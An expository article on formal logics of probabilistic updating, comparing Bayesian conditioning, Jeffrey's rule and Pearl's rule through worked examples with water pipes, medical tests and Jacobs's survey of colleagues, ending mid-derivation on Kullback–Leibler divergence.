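# Symbolic logics of probabilistic updating: Bayesian conditioning, Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule as operations with rules of derivation

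## What a logic of probabilistic updating would have to contain

Probabilistic updating is the change of a probability distribution in response to evidence, as when a doctor revises the chance of an illness after a test result. The standard rule, Bayesian conditioning, removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Other rules exist for evidence that is uncertain or arrives in several pieces. The two best known are Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both extend Bayesian conditioning, but in general they give different results, as *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) shows.

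A symbolic logic of updating would be a formal language with a symbol for the update and rules for deriving statements about the new probabilities from statements about the old ones. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), the computer scientist Bart Jacobs described a logic that covers the various updating rules together as a goal still to be reached.

### Distributions, predicates and channels

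Jacobs introduces updating with a pump that pushes one litre of water per second through three pipes. Half of the flow leaves by the left pipe, a third by the middle and a sixth by the right. These shares form a distribution, usually written ω, which assigns probabilities adding up to 1 to the elements of a finite set. For a single drop of water, we can also read ω as an agent's state of belief about which pipe the drop will leave by.

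Someone blocks the middle pipe. The pump still delivers a litre per second, at higher pressure, so the other two pipes carry all of it. The left pipe is still three times as wide as the right one, so it carries 3/4 of the flow and the right pipe carries 1/4. These figures come from dividing each remaining share, 1/2 and 1/6, by their total, 2/3, which is called normalisation. The distribution before the change is the prior and the one after it is the posterior. For the agent wondering which pipe the drop left by, blocking the middle pipe corresponds to learning that the drop did not leave by that pipe.

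In a second version of the example, a tap only partly blocks each pipe. The taps are open by 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. The new flow through a pipe depends on its width and how far its tap is open, so we multiply these two numbers for each pipe and then normalise the results.

| Pipe | Prior | Posterior, middle blocked | Openness of tap | Prior × openness | Posterior, three taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
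| Left | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 12/19 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/19 |
| Right | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 3/19 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 19/36 | 1 |

The evidence in both versions is a predicate, a function p that gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1. The blocked pipe corresponds to the values 1, 0, 1. A predicate that takes only the values 0 and 1 is sharp, and it carries the same information as an ordinary event or proposition. The taps correspond to a soft predicate, with values in between. The validity of p in ω, written ω ⊨ p, is the expected value of p: multiply each probability by the value of p there and add up the results. For the taps this gives 19/36. For a sharp predicate the validity is just the probability of the event, here 2/3. The Bayesian update of ω with p, written ω|p, then has a one-line definition:

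(ω|p)(x) = ω(x) · p(x) / (ω ⊨ p)

If the validity of p is 0 the update does not exist. With every pipe blocked there is no flow left to rescale.

The conjunction p & q of two predicates is the predicate whose value at each point is the product of the values of p and q. If p is soft, p & p differs from p. For example, where p has value 1/2, p & p has value 1/4. Jacobs and Zanasi (2020) point out in *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* that p & p = p holds exactly when p is sharp.

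Soft predicates become unavoidable once the evidence concerns something other than the possibilities themselves. Suppose nobody can see the pipes, but a detector clicks with probability 2/3 if the drop leaves by the left pipe, 1/3 if by the middle and 1/2 if by the right, and otherwise stays silent. These probabilities define a channel, which gives a distribution over observable outcomes for each hidden state. Pushing the distribution ω forward through the channel predicts a click with probability 19/36. Pulling the event "click" back through the channel gives a predicate on the pipes with the values 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, the same values as the taps. Pulling back can therefore turn a sharp event into a soft predicate, which is the main technical reason Jacobs and Zanasi give for admitting soft predicates. The validity is 19/36 whether one computes it for the event on the detector or for the predicate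 on the pipes, and they report that the two validities are equal for every channel.

The detector also illustrates the difference between hard and soft evidence. A click that everyone hears is hard evidence about the detector because it settles whether the detector clicked, even though it only shifts the probabilities of the pipes. A listener who is 80% sure of having heard a click has soft evidence, which shifts the probability that the detector clicked without settling whether it did.

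### Conditional probability is not yet updating

Textbooks define the probability of A given B as the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. For the pipes, the probability of "left" given "not middle" is 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4. This is also the posterior probability of "left" after the agent learns "not middle". The definition is not a rule of updating, though the matching numbers make the two easy to confuse. The conditional probability depends only on the prior, so an agent can calculate it without receiving any news. An update happens only when the agent replaces one distribution with another.

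In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the axioms of probability do not justify this step. If an agent with the prior 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 learns that the drop did not leave by the middle and then gives "left" and "right" a probability of 1/2 each, both the old and the new distribution satisfy the axioms. Each axiom constrains a single distribution, so none of them can rule out the change from one to the other, however odd it looks.

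Bayesian epistemologists, who study how strongly people ought to believe things, therefore work with two norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes. Probabilism is synchronic and requires degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms at each moment. The Principle of Conditionalization is diachronic and requires the agent to change those degrees by setting the excluded possibilities to zero and rescaling the others by a common factor. One reason to rescale this way is that "not middle" is true in both remaining cases and so favours neither, which suggests that an agent who was three times as confident of "left" as of "right" should remain so.

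Philosophers have looked for something firmer than this intuition. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended to updating a kind of argument known as a Dutch book, which exposes a fault in someone's beliefs by finding bets that each look fair to that person and jointly guarantee a loss. The pipes supply a small case. The agent plans to split belief evenly between left and right after the news, and a bookmaker knows this. Beforehand the bookmaker sells the agent three tickets, each at a price the agent considers fair:

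- $12 if the drop leaves by the left pipe, for $6;
- $9 if it leaves by the middle pipe, for $3;
- $3 if it does not leave by the middle pipe, for $2.

If the news is "not middle", the bookmaker buys the $12 ticket back for $6, a price the agent by then also considers fair. The agent has paid $11. If the drop leaves by the middle, the agent collects $9. If it does not, the agent collects $3 on one ticket and $6 from the resale. The agent loses $2 either way. An agent who conditions would have asked $9 for the ticket and gained $1 in the second case, so these bets would not guarantee a loss.

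The argument applies only to someone who has decided in advance on a response that the bookmaker can anticipate, and it gives a practical reason where many philosophers want one about truth. In 2020, R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew argued for Conditionalization from the accuracy of beliefs instead. Whichever argument succeeds, a logic has to include updating as a separate operation, because updating can't be derived from the axioms. Such a logic can describe the results of an update without settling whether anyone ought to perform it.

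### Why the distribution needs a name

The usual notation for the probability of an event A is P(A), and it leaves the distribution unmentioned. This does no harm while there is only one distribution around. Updating brings in a second. Let E be the event "left or right". Its probability is 2/3 before the agent learns it and 1 afterwards. Anyone who tries to write down, in the usual notation, that E is more probable after the learning than before ends up with P(E) > P(E), which is false of every number. With names for the two distributions the statement is easy to write:

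(ω|E ⊨ E) > (ω ⊨ E)

Jacobs proves the general version, with ≥ in place of >, for every predicate of non-zero validity. In the three-taps example, the validity rises from 19/36 (about 0.53) to 65/114 (about 0.57). He regards this inequality as basic to learning and remarks that it "cannot be expressed at all" when the distribution is implicit.

That is slightly too strong, or at least needs explaining. A textbook can state the similar-looking equation P(E | E) = 1, but it defines the left side as a ratio within the prior, and only events can appear on either side of the bar, so the taps do not fit. Philosophers also write P with the subscripts "old" and "new". This works because the subscripts name the distributions, but one still has to add how the new distribution came from the old. The expression ω|p contains that information.

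Jacobs and Zanasi have a further complaint about the bar. Written next to P(B), the expression P(B | A) suggests that "B | A" is a complicated event whose probability one then looks up. On their account conditioning acts on the distribution, and the conditional probability is the validity of B in the updated distribution:

(ω|A ⊨ B) = (ω ⊨ A & B) / (ω ⊨ A)

This equation, the product rule, has the posterior on its left and only the prior on its right. It follows from the definition of the update, so it does not close Hacking's gap, but it makes the gap visible because the two sides no longer look alike.

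### Derivation rules, soundness and completeness

A derivation rule lets us derive one formula from others based only on their form. For example, we can derive "q" from "p or q" and "if p then q" without knowing what p and q mean.

Whether the rule is a good one depends on what the formulas are about. In the probabilistic reading described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), an argument is valid if every distribution that gives its premises probability 1 also gives its conclusion probability 1. The example is valid because the probability of q always equals the sum of the probabilities of the two premises minus 1, which is 1 when both premises have probability 1. The same identity covers uncertain premises, so if their probabilities are 6/7 and 5/7, the conclusion has probability 4/7. A rule leading from "p or q" to "q" fails, because with the middle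 pipe blocked, "left or right" has probability 1 but "right" has only 1/4.

A system is sound if everything derivable in it is true in all models, which here are distributions. A single bad rule makes a system unsound. A system is complete if everything true in all models is derivable in it. A system whose only rule is the good one above is sound but far from complete, because it cannot derive "p" from "p and q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains soundness as not having too many deductions and completeness as having enough. Classical propositional logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is both sound and complete under the probabilistic reading.

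Yet the logic contains nothing about updating. Its formulas are built from propositional variables such as p and q, and probability distributions appear only in the definition of validity. Completeness is always relative to a language, and it is easier to achieve when the language can express little.

A derivation about updating would need richer formulas. Suppose a system has the product rule and, for sharp predicates, the equation E & E = E. Then it takes three steps to derive that a sharp proposition is certain once learned:

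(ω|E ⊨ E) = (ω ⊨ E & E) / (ω ⊨ E) = (ω ⊨ E) / (ω ⊨ E) = 1

The first step is the product rule, the second replaces E & E by E, and the third cancels. None of them involves particular numbers. The second step is unavailable for a soft predicate, because the validity after updating can be less than 1, as in the taps example, where it is only 65/114. The derivation also needs the side condition that E has non-zero validity in ω, since without it the system would allow division by zero.

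### Jacobs's goal and five requirements

Jacobs lists many laws of this kind and proves them by ordinary mathematics about finite distributions. A logic would also need a fixed grammar, a fixed set of rules, and a theorem that those rules suffice. At the end of his paper, he describes a symbolic logic for the various forms of updating, "with appropriate derivation rules", as "a point on the horizon".

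He finds the present language of probability "deficient" because it assigns probabilities to events and does not treat distributions, predicates, updates and channels as objects in their own right. Part of his evidence is a question about repeated medical tests that he sent to about a hundred colleagues. The seventeen who replied gave a wide variety of answers. This is weak evidence that a whole language is deficient, as he partly concedes. He also deliberately left open whether all the tests were on the same person, so the answers could have varied in any notation. The inequality that P(A) cannot express is a better argument.

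We can use Jacobs's and Hacking's remarks to list what a system would need to count as the logic Jacobs has in mind.

1. Names for states and for evidence. Two distributions must be able to occur in one formula, and the evidence must include soft predicates and whatever comes back through a channel.
2. An operator for each update. Bayesian conditioning, Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule each need a symbol, and the result must again be a state, so that one can update it further.
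3. Rules linking posterior to prior. The product rule does this for Bayesian conditioning, and the other updates need counterparts, with side conditions for evidence of validity zero.
4. Rules linking the updates to one another. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025), for instance, contains a proof that Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules coincide when the observation is a single definite outcome, such as an audible click. A logic should be able to derive facts like this one.
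5. Soundness and completeness for the whole language, updates included. Complete systems exist for parts of it: van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi, writing in 2009, took as one starting point Kooi's complete logic of probabilities after public announcements.

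## Bayesian conditioning, Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule on the same evidence

The Bayesian update ω|p takes a single predicate p on the possibilities themselves. Evidence often comes in another form, such as an uncertain witness report or several conflicting test results. Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule both reduce such evidence to Bayesian updates. Jeffrey's rule performs several updates and averages the results, while Pearl's rule combines the evidence before performing a single update.

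### Jeffrey's rule for a partition

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 example was an observation by candlelight. Joseph Halpern's textbook has a similar example with numbers, and *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) works it out under both Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule. An object is red, blue, green or yellow. An agent gives the first three colours a probability of 1/5 each and yellow 2/5. After a glimpse in a dim room, the agent thinks the object is probably one of the darker colours, and so raises the probability of "green or blue" from 2/5 to 7/10 and lowers that of "red or yellow" from 3/5 to 3/10.

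The agent has not learned for certain that the object is green or blue, so conditioning on that event would go too far. Jeffrey's rule starts instead from a partition, which divides the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. Experience gives the cells U₁, …, Uₙ new probabilities r₁, …, rₙ. The rule conditions the prior on each cell separately and averages the results with these weights:

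ω_J = r₁ · ω|U₁ + … + rₙ · ω|Uₙ

Conditioning on "green or blue" gives each of the two colours 1/2, and that cell has probability 7/10, so each colour ends up with 7/20. The other cell has probability 3/10, and yellow is twice as probable as red in it, so yellow gets 1/5 and red 1/10.

Probabilities conditional on a cell stay the same, so blue is still as probable as green, and yellow is still twice as probable as red. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) treats this as the essence of the rule, which remains even when a non-classical logic replaces classical logic. As Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) explain in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, the rule applies only if whatever prompted the new cell probabilities does not also change the probabilities conditional on each cell. If the glimpse had made blue look more likely than green, the agent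 would have needed smaller cells. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets probability 1.

### Both rules with a channel

With a medical test, the uncertainty may concern the result while the question concerns the illness. A channel c connects the two. Let c(x)(y) be the probability of outcome y in the hidden state x, and let p_y be outcome y pulled back, the predicate with the value c(x)(y) at x. If ρ(y) is the new probability of outcome y, Jeffrey's rule becomes:

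ω_J = the sum over all outcomes y of ρ(y) · ω|p_y

This agrees with the original version when the channel maps each possibility, without error, to its cell in a partition. The predicate for a cell is then 1 inside the cell and 0 outside it, so the two formulas match term by term.

The other direction takes one more step. Given any channel, consider pairs of a hidden state and an outcome, where the pair (x, y) has the prior probability ω(x) · c(x)(y). The outcomes divide these pairs into cells, one for each y. Jeffrey's original rule gives the pair (x, y) the new probability

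ρ(y) · ω(x) · c(x)(y) / (ω ⊨ p_y)

which is ρ(y) times the probability of x in ω|p_y. Adding up over the outcomes gives the channel formula. So the version with a channel is the original rule applied to pairs, after which one ignores the outcome and keeps the hidden state.

Pearl's rule takes a predicate q on the outcomes, where q(y) measures how strongly the evidence supports y. It pulls q back to a predicate p on the hidden states and updates once:

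p(x) = the sum over all outcomes y of c(x)(y) · q(y), and ω_P = ω|p

Only the ratios between the values of q matter, because a common factor cancels in the normalisation, so 3/4 and 1/4 have the same effect as 3/5 and 1/5. Pearl introduced the method in 1988 under the name "virtual evidence". He imagined one further observation that depends only on the outcome and occurs with probability q(y) if the outcome is y. The rule conditions on that observation in the ordinary way.

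### The unclear test

*Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* gives a small example where Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule disagree. A third of the population has an illness. A sick person tests positive with probability 75% (the test's sensitivity), and a healthy person tests negative with probability 50% (its specificity). A patient gets an unclear result, which means positive with probability 3/4 and negative with probability 1/4.

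| True result | Ill | Healthy | Total | Probability of illness given this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 3/7 |
| Negative | 1/12 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/5 |

Jeffrey's rule averages the last column with the weights 3/4 and 1/4:

3/4 · 3/7 + 1/4 · 1/5 = 13/35, or about 37.1%

Pearl's rule pulls the values 3/4 and 1/4 back through the test. A sick patient gets the value 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8 and a healthy one 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/2. The update is then:

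(1/3 · 5/8) / (1/3 · 5/8 + 2/3 · 1/2) = 5/13, or about 38.5%

Both rules take the extra suspicion of about 5% from the same test, but their answers differ because they weight its two possible results differently. Pearl's answer is also an average of 3/7 and 1/5, but with the weights 21/26 and 5/26. These weights come from updating the predicted result, 7/12 positive and 5/12 negative, with q. Jacobs proves that this holds for every channel. Pearl's rule therefore combines the report with the prior expectation that the test would be positive, which gives a positive result a probability of about 81%. Jeffrey's rule takes 3/4 as the final probability of a positive, so its weights don't depend on the earlier expectation of 7/12.

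Under the posterior from Jeffrey's rule, a second test would be positive with probability 83/140, about 59%, rather than 3/4, because even a sick patient has only a 75% chance of testing positive. With a partition, the posterior always reproduces the new probabilities of the cells. Some earlier work had therefore specified the evidence for Jeffrey's rule by its effect on the posterior, but Jacobs points out that this fails for channels in general.

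One can translate between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's. Dividing each test result's new probability by its predicted probability gives 9/7 for positive and 3/5 for negative, a ratio of 15 to 7. With this ratio, Pearl's rule yields 13/35, which is also Jeffrey's answer. Because the translation uses the prior, this ratio would not reproduce Jeffrey's answer for a patient from a population with a different prior.

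### What the uncertainty is about

In the unclear test the gap is little more than one percentage point. It grows when the prior strongly favours one outcome. In another example of Jacobs's, 1% of people have a disease, and the test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. About 6% of people test positive. Someone reads a result in bad light and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's rule gives 3%. Even after the reading, the probability that the test was positive is only about 20% under Pearl's rule, because positive results are rare.

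The two rules differ even more on a textbook question about a burglar alarm. The prior probability of a burglary is 1%, and we are 70% sure we heard the alarm. Barber's 2012 textbook gives a 69% probability of a burglary, which is the answer from Jeffrey's rule. Jacobs and Zanasi used Pearl's rule and got 2%.

The arithmetic is correct in both answers, but "70% sure" is ambiguous. It can describe an opinion that already takes everything into account, including how rarely the alarm sounds, or only the quality of the sound. Munk and colleagues propose choosing the rule by the wording, though they say such guidelines are not fundamental truths. They would use Jeffrey's rule for "The result is positive with probability 3/4" and Pearl's rule for "A positive result explains the evidence three times as well as a negative one".

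The guideline is useful, but the wording may not be enough to choose a rule without knowing how someone arrived at the number. For example, we might read that an unclear result means positive 75% of the time. If a clinic counted this among patients like the one in question, the figure already includes how common positives are, and Jeffrey's rule is appropriate. If a laboratory counted it on equal numbers of positive and negative samples, the figure only gives a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, which we still need to combine with the prior using Pearl's rule.

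The same ambiguity affects measurements. Munk and colleagues describe an experiment to determine gravity from the time a ball takes to drop, recorded as 0.5 seconds plus or minus 0.05. The recorded range can mean that the true time probably lies within it, or that readings scatter by that much around the true time. They suspect that physicists often use virtual evidence when the first meaning, and therefore Jeffrey's rule, would be correct.

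Jacobs suggested in 2018 that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting a belief and Pearl's for improving it, but conceded that this remains vague. In an example he takes from Dietrich, List and Bradley, one letter prompts both kinds of update. Ann is considering Bob for a job. She thinks he is competent with probability 1/2, and that competence and experience usually go together. Bob's letter is in poor English, which she had not thought to consider, so she lowers the probability of competence to 1/8, an update by Jeffrey's rule with two cells. She then reads that he has relevant experience and conditions on it, which raises the probability to 4/11. If the English had been good enough not to attract notice, the same news would have raised it from 1/2 to 4/5.

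### Three tests

Several clear results raise a different problem from one unclear result. In the question that Jacobs sent to colleagues, a disease has a prevalence of 5%, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Three tests give two positives and one negative. What is the probability of disease now?

A single positive raises it from 5% to 9/85, about 10.6%. A single negative lowers it to 1/115, about 0.9%. Jeffrey's rule uses the frequencies of the results as weights:

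2/3 · 9/85 + 1/3 · 1/115 = 431/5865, or about 7.3%

Pearl's rule takes the conjunction of the three predicates, which has the value 9/10 · 9/10 · 1/10 = 0.081 for a sick person and 2/5 · 2/5 · 3/5 = 0.096 for a healthy person. Updating with these values gives a disease probability of 27/635, or about 4.3%. This is lower than the prior, although most of the tests were positive, because a positive result is only 9/4 times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, while a negative result is six times as probable for a healthy person. The three results together multiply the odds of disease by 9/4 · 9/4 · 1/6 = 27/32, slightly less than 1.

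We get a third answer if we summarise the results as "two thirds positive" and treat this like the unclear test, with a predicate that has the value 2/3 at positive and 1/3 at negative. Pulling the predicate back gives 19/30 for a sick person and 7/15 for a healthy one, and the posterior is exactly 1/15, about 6.7%.

Both 4.3% and 6.7% come from turning all the evidence into one predicate and updating once, so either can be called the result of "Pearl's rule". Jacobs and Stein (2023) distinguish the two procedures in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*. The conjunction multiplies the predicates for the individual results, and the soft predicate averages them. Here we know the results of three tests, so the conjunction is appropriate. The average, which gives 1/15 (6.7%), would suit a single test whose result was reported unreliably.

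Jacobs and Stein use the same example with a better test, whose specificity is 95%:

| Method | Specificity 60% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 7.3% | 33% |
| Pearl's rule, conjunction of the results | 4.3% | 64% |
| Pearl's rule, one soft predicate | 6.7% | 9% |

The conjunction gives the lowest answer for the poor test and the highest for the good one, so which method is more cautious depends on the test. With 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, Jeffrey's rule and the soft predicate give the same answers as before, because they depend only on the proportions. But the conjunction now makes it practically certain that the person is sick with the better test, and that the person is healthy with the poorer one, since 27/32 to the thousandth power is almost zero.

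Jacobs and Stein illustrate the difference between Jeffrey's rule and the soft predicate with a doorman at a club that wants 75% rock fans. A device shows "rock" three quarters of the time and "pop" otherwise, and the doorman admits the next person in the queue only if their taste matches the display. Suppose a fifth of the queue prefers rock. If the doorman asks for a new display after every person, as with the soft predicate, many people are turned away, mostly pop fans facing "rock", and about 43% of those admitted are rock fans. If the doorman keeps each display until someone matches it, as with Jeffrey's rule, the share is 75%. If age goes with taste in music, the second policy also determines how the club's mix of ages changes, with age as the hidden state.

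### One person or three people

Jacobs does not say who took the tests. If one person took all three, that person was either sick or healthy each time, so the conjunction is the right predicate. The calculation assumes that the test errs independently on each occasion. It would need a different channel for a patient with a condition that regularly causes false positives.

Jeffrey's 7.3% applies to a group of three people chosen at random from the population. The two with positive results each have a 9/85 probability of disease, and the one with a negative result has a 1/115 probability. If we pick one of the three without looking at the results, the probability that this person is sick is 7.3%, which is also the expected share of sick people in the group. Jacobs and Stein prove this for groups of any size. If we use ordinary Bayesian conditioning to update the distribution over possible groups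 on the group's results, then pick a member at random, the distribution for that member is Jeffrey's posterior. On this reading, both rules condition in the standard way, Pearl's on facts about a person and Jeffrey's on facts about a group.

Jacobs calls the first approach clinical and the second epidemiological. Even before any updating, they give different probabilities for two positives and one negative. For three people, we multiply the overall probabilities of the results, 17/40 for each positive and 23/40 for the negative, and then multiply by 3 for the possible orders, which gives about 31.2%. For one person, the results all depend on the same state of health, and the probability is about 28.6%.

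The 7.3% is not the new prevalence in the whole population. If we know that the prevalence is 5%, three more tests do not change it. If we do not know it, applying Jeffrey's rule once is only the first step in estimating it. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) considers this problem, in which the test is known but the distribution of the hidden states is not. The method applies Jeffrey's rule repeatedly with the same observed frequencies until the estimate settles. With Jacobs's numbers, the second round gives 10.5%, and the estimate moves towards 53%, the prevalence at which two thirds of tests would be positive. The original 5% then serves only as a starting point, and three tests are far too few for such an estimate.

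Jacobs argues informally that the probability of disease should rise. The prior predicts 42.5% positive tests, but 67% were positive, so a higher posterior "makes sense". This argument is convincing for a group but not for one person. A sick person should test positive 90% of the time and a healthy person 40%, so two positives out of three fit a healthy person slightly better.

Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule agree when there is one test with one clear result. Jeffrey's average then has a single term with weight 1. Pearl's predicate is 1 at the observed result and 0 at the other, so pulling it back gives the same predicate that Jeffrey's rule uses. In the example of the unclear test, a clear positive gives 3/7 under both rules. The two readings also coincide, because the group contains only one person.

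### The seventeen replies

Jacobs asked colleagues in AI and medical statistics for the likelihood of the three results, the posterior probability of disease, and the likelihood of getting the same results again with the posterior as the new prior. If anything seemed incomplete, he told them to state their own interpretation instead of asking him.

Of the seventeen people who replied, most of those in AI calculated as if all the tests were on one person and used Pearl's rule throughout. Most of the medical statisticians calculated the likelihood as if the tests were on separate people, and several said they assumed the tests were independent. Nobody used Jeffrey's rule for the posterior. Three of the medical statisticians switched to Pearl's rule there, so they treated the tests as belonging to three people for the likelihood and to one person for the posterior.

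We cannot estimate how common each approach is from seventeen replies by one researcher's acquaintances, and even the contrast between the two fields depends on a handful of people in each. The three who changed their reading halfway are more interesting, because ordinary notation does not show whether three results come from three draws or from one draw used three times. Jacobs's notation does show this, though we can only guess whether it would have kept them from switching.

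### The free energy update

Jacobs compares the two rules with another one, the variational free energy update. It comes from predictive coding, a theory in cognitive science on which the mind constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself. Suppose the evidence consists of predicates p₁, …, pₙ with frequencies f₁, …, fₙ that add up to 1. The update raises each predicate to the power of its frequency, takes the conjunction, and conditions on it:

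ω_F = ω|(p₁^f₁ & … & pₙ^fₙ)

For two equally frequent pieces of evidence, this means taking square roots. For Jacobs's three tests, the powers are 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of disease is about 4.7%. This is below the prior, as with the conjunction, but closer to it because the powers add up to 1 instead of 3. As with Jeffrey's rule, three thousand tests in the same proportions would give the same answer as three.

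Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted arithmetic average of the separate updates ω|p₁, …, ω|pₙ, while the free energy update takes their weighted geometric average and normalises it. The result, ω_F, is the distribution ρ that minimises the weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences D(ρ, ω|pᵢ), which measure how far ρ is from each separate update. In predictive coding this amounts to minimising a quantity known as free energy, which gives the update its name. Jacobs treats the update as an approximation to Jeffrey's rule that needs only one normalisation, where Jeffrey's rule needs one for each distinct piece of evidence.

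Tolpin and colleagues proposed a similar formula in 2021 for evidence in the form of a distribution over outcomes. It also raises the outcomes' probabilities to powers and multiplies them, but then divides by a constant that can differ between hidden states. Munk and colleagues recommend this formula when the evidence is the distribution of outcomes given a particular hidden state, rather than an opinion about a single result or a report on its reliability.

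## The laws that each rule obeys, and the dispute over order

Most of the laws Jacobs lists for the updates take a line or two to prove. Under these laws, the order of the evidence never matters for Bayesian updates or Pearl's rule, but it often matters for Jeffrey's rule. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether this dependence on order is a defect.

### Laws for Bayesian updates

Let ⊤ be the predicate with the value 1 everywhere, ¬p the predicate with the value 1 − p(x) at x, and s·p the predicate p multiplied by a positive constant s. The following laws hold whenever the updates in them exist:

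- Truth: ω|⊤ = ω
- Scaling: ω|(s·p) = ω|p
- Composition: (ω|p)|q = ω|(p & q)
- Product rule: (ω|p ⊨ q) = (ω ⊨ p & q) / (ω ⊨ p)
- Bayes' theorem: (ω|p ⊨ q) = (ω|q ⊨ p) · (ω ⊨ q) / (ω ⊨ p)
- Averaging: ω = (ω ⊨ p) · ω|p + (ω ⊨ ¬p) · ω|¬p
- Increase: (ω|p ⊨ p) ≥ (ω ⊨ p)

Truth and scaling hold because normalisation removes any factor that all the possibilities share. Composition holds for the same reason. Updating on p and then on q multiplies each ω(x) by p(x) · q(x) and a constant, and so does updating on p & q. Both results add up to 1, so they are equal. Since p & q is the same predicate as q & p, Bayesian updates give the same result in either order.

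We get Bayes' theorem by applying the product rule twice. Both (ω|p ⊨ q) · (ω ⊨ p) and (ω|q ⊨ p) · (ω ⊨ q) equal the validity of p & q in ω, so they equal each other.

In the averaging law, the weights cancel the denominators of the two updates, leaving ω(x) · p(x) + ω(x) · (1 − p(x)) = ω(x) at each x. For example, the detector on the water pipes clicks with probability 19/36, and a click raises the probability of the left pipe from 1/2 to 12/19, while silence, which has probability 17/36, lowers it to 6/17. The weighted average is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the original probability. So an agent can expect the detector to change the probability of "left", but not to raise it on average.

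Jacobs proves the increase law by a maximisation argument, but there is a shorter proof. By the product rule, the left side of the law is (ω ⊨ p & p) / (ω ⊨ p), so the law amounts to (ω ⊨ p & p) ≥ (ω ⊨ p)². The difference between the two sides of this inequality is the variance of p, the expected squared distance of p from its average, which can't be negative. It is zero only if p has the same value at every possibility with non-zero probability. A calculus could therefore derive the increase law from the product rule if it also contained enough arithmetic to show that squares are not negative.

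These laws already allow short derivations without any particular distribution. Suppose the three taps on the pipes are open by 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, and call this predicate p. Let q have the values 1/2, 1 and 2/3. Then p & q has the value 1/3 everywhere, so

(ω|p)|q = ω|(p & q) = ω|(1/3 · ⊤) = ω|⊤ = ω

The second update undoes the first. This works for any soft predicate without zeros, but not for one with a zero, because no Bayesian update can raise a probability from zero. An agent who conditions on a proposition therefore becomes certain of it and can never lose that certainty by further conditioning. Weisberg explains in *Varieties of Bayesianism* that this permanence was one reason Jeffrey looked for a less demanding rule.

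### Laws for Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule

Pearl's rule is a Bayesian update with a predicate pulled back through a channel, so it obeys the same laws as Bayesian updating. For example, evidence that supports every outcome equally changes nothing. Its pulled-back predicate has the same value everywhere, so it is a scaled version of the truth predicate. Scaling a predicate doesn't affect the update, and updating with truth leaves the distribution unchanged.

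However, pulling back a conjunction is not the same as pulling back its parts and then taking their conjunction. No single test can be both positive and negative, so the conjunction of these two results is 0 and remains 0 when pulled back. But if we pull the results back separately through the test with 90% sensitivity, their conjunction has the value 9/10 · 1/10 = 0.09 for a sick person. This is the probability that two tests on that person come out positive and then negative, so a calculus that equated the two operations would not distinguish one test from two.

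Jeffrey's rule leaves the prior unchanged under a different condition, namely that the new probabilities of the outcomes match the predicted ones. The proof is the one for averaging, with a term for each outcome instead of one for p and one for ¬p. In the example of the three tests, the predicted probability of a positive is 17/40, so if exactly 17 of 40 tests in a group were positive, the probability of disease would stay at 5%.

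The two rules also differ on contradictory evidence. Suppose one report places the drop of water in the middle pipe, another excludes that pipe, and both have equal weight. Pearl's rule gives no result, because the conjunction of the reports has validity 0. Jeffrey's rule averages the two updates and gives the left pipe 3/8, the middle pipe 1/2 and the right pipe 1/8. Its side condition requires only that each report with positive weight have non-zero validity, so the reports need not be compatible.

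Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition, leaves the probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged, a property philosophers call rigidity. Rigidity and the new cell probabilities together determine the posterior, because the new probability of any proposition is the average of its probabilities conditional on the cells, weighted by the cells' new probabilities. A second Jeffrey update on the same partition therefore overrides the first, at least if the first left no cell with probability zero.

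### Divergence from the evidence

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions ρ and π over the same outcomes, it is

D(ρ, π) = the sum over all outcomes y of ρ(y) · ln(ρ(y) / π(y))

where ln is the natural logarithm and outcomes with ρ(y) = 0 count as zero. The divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if the distributions are equal. To see this, note that ln t is at most t − 1, so −D(ρ, π) is at most the sum of π(y) − ρ(y), which is at most 0. It is not an ordinary distance, because it depends on which distribution comes first. From a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51, but in the other direction it is about 0.37.

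Let ρ now be the evidence for Jeffrey's rule, π the prediction from the prior ω, and π_J the prediction from the posterior ω_J. Then D(ρ, π_J) is at most D(ρ, π), so the new prediction is at least as close to the evidence as the old one. Jacobs and Stein call the proof "remarkably hard", but a fairly short one is possible. For each outcome y, let p_y be its pulled-back predicate. The definition of the Bayesian update gives

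π_J(y) / π(y) = the sum over all x of (ω|p_y)(x) · ω_J(x) / ω(x)

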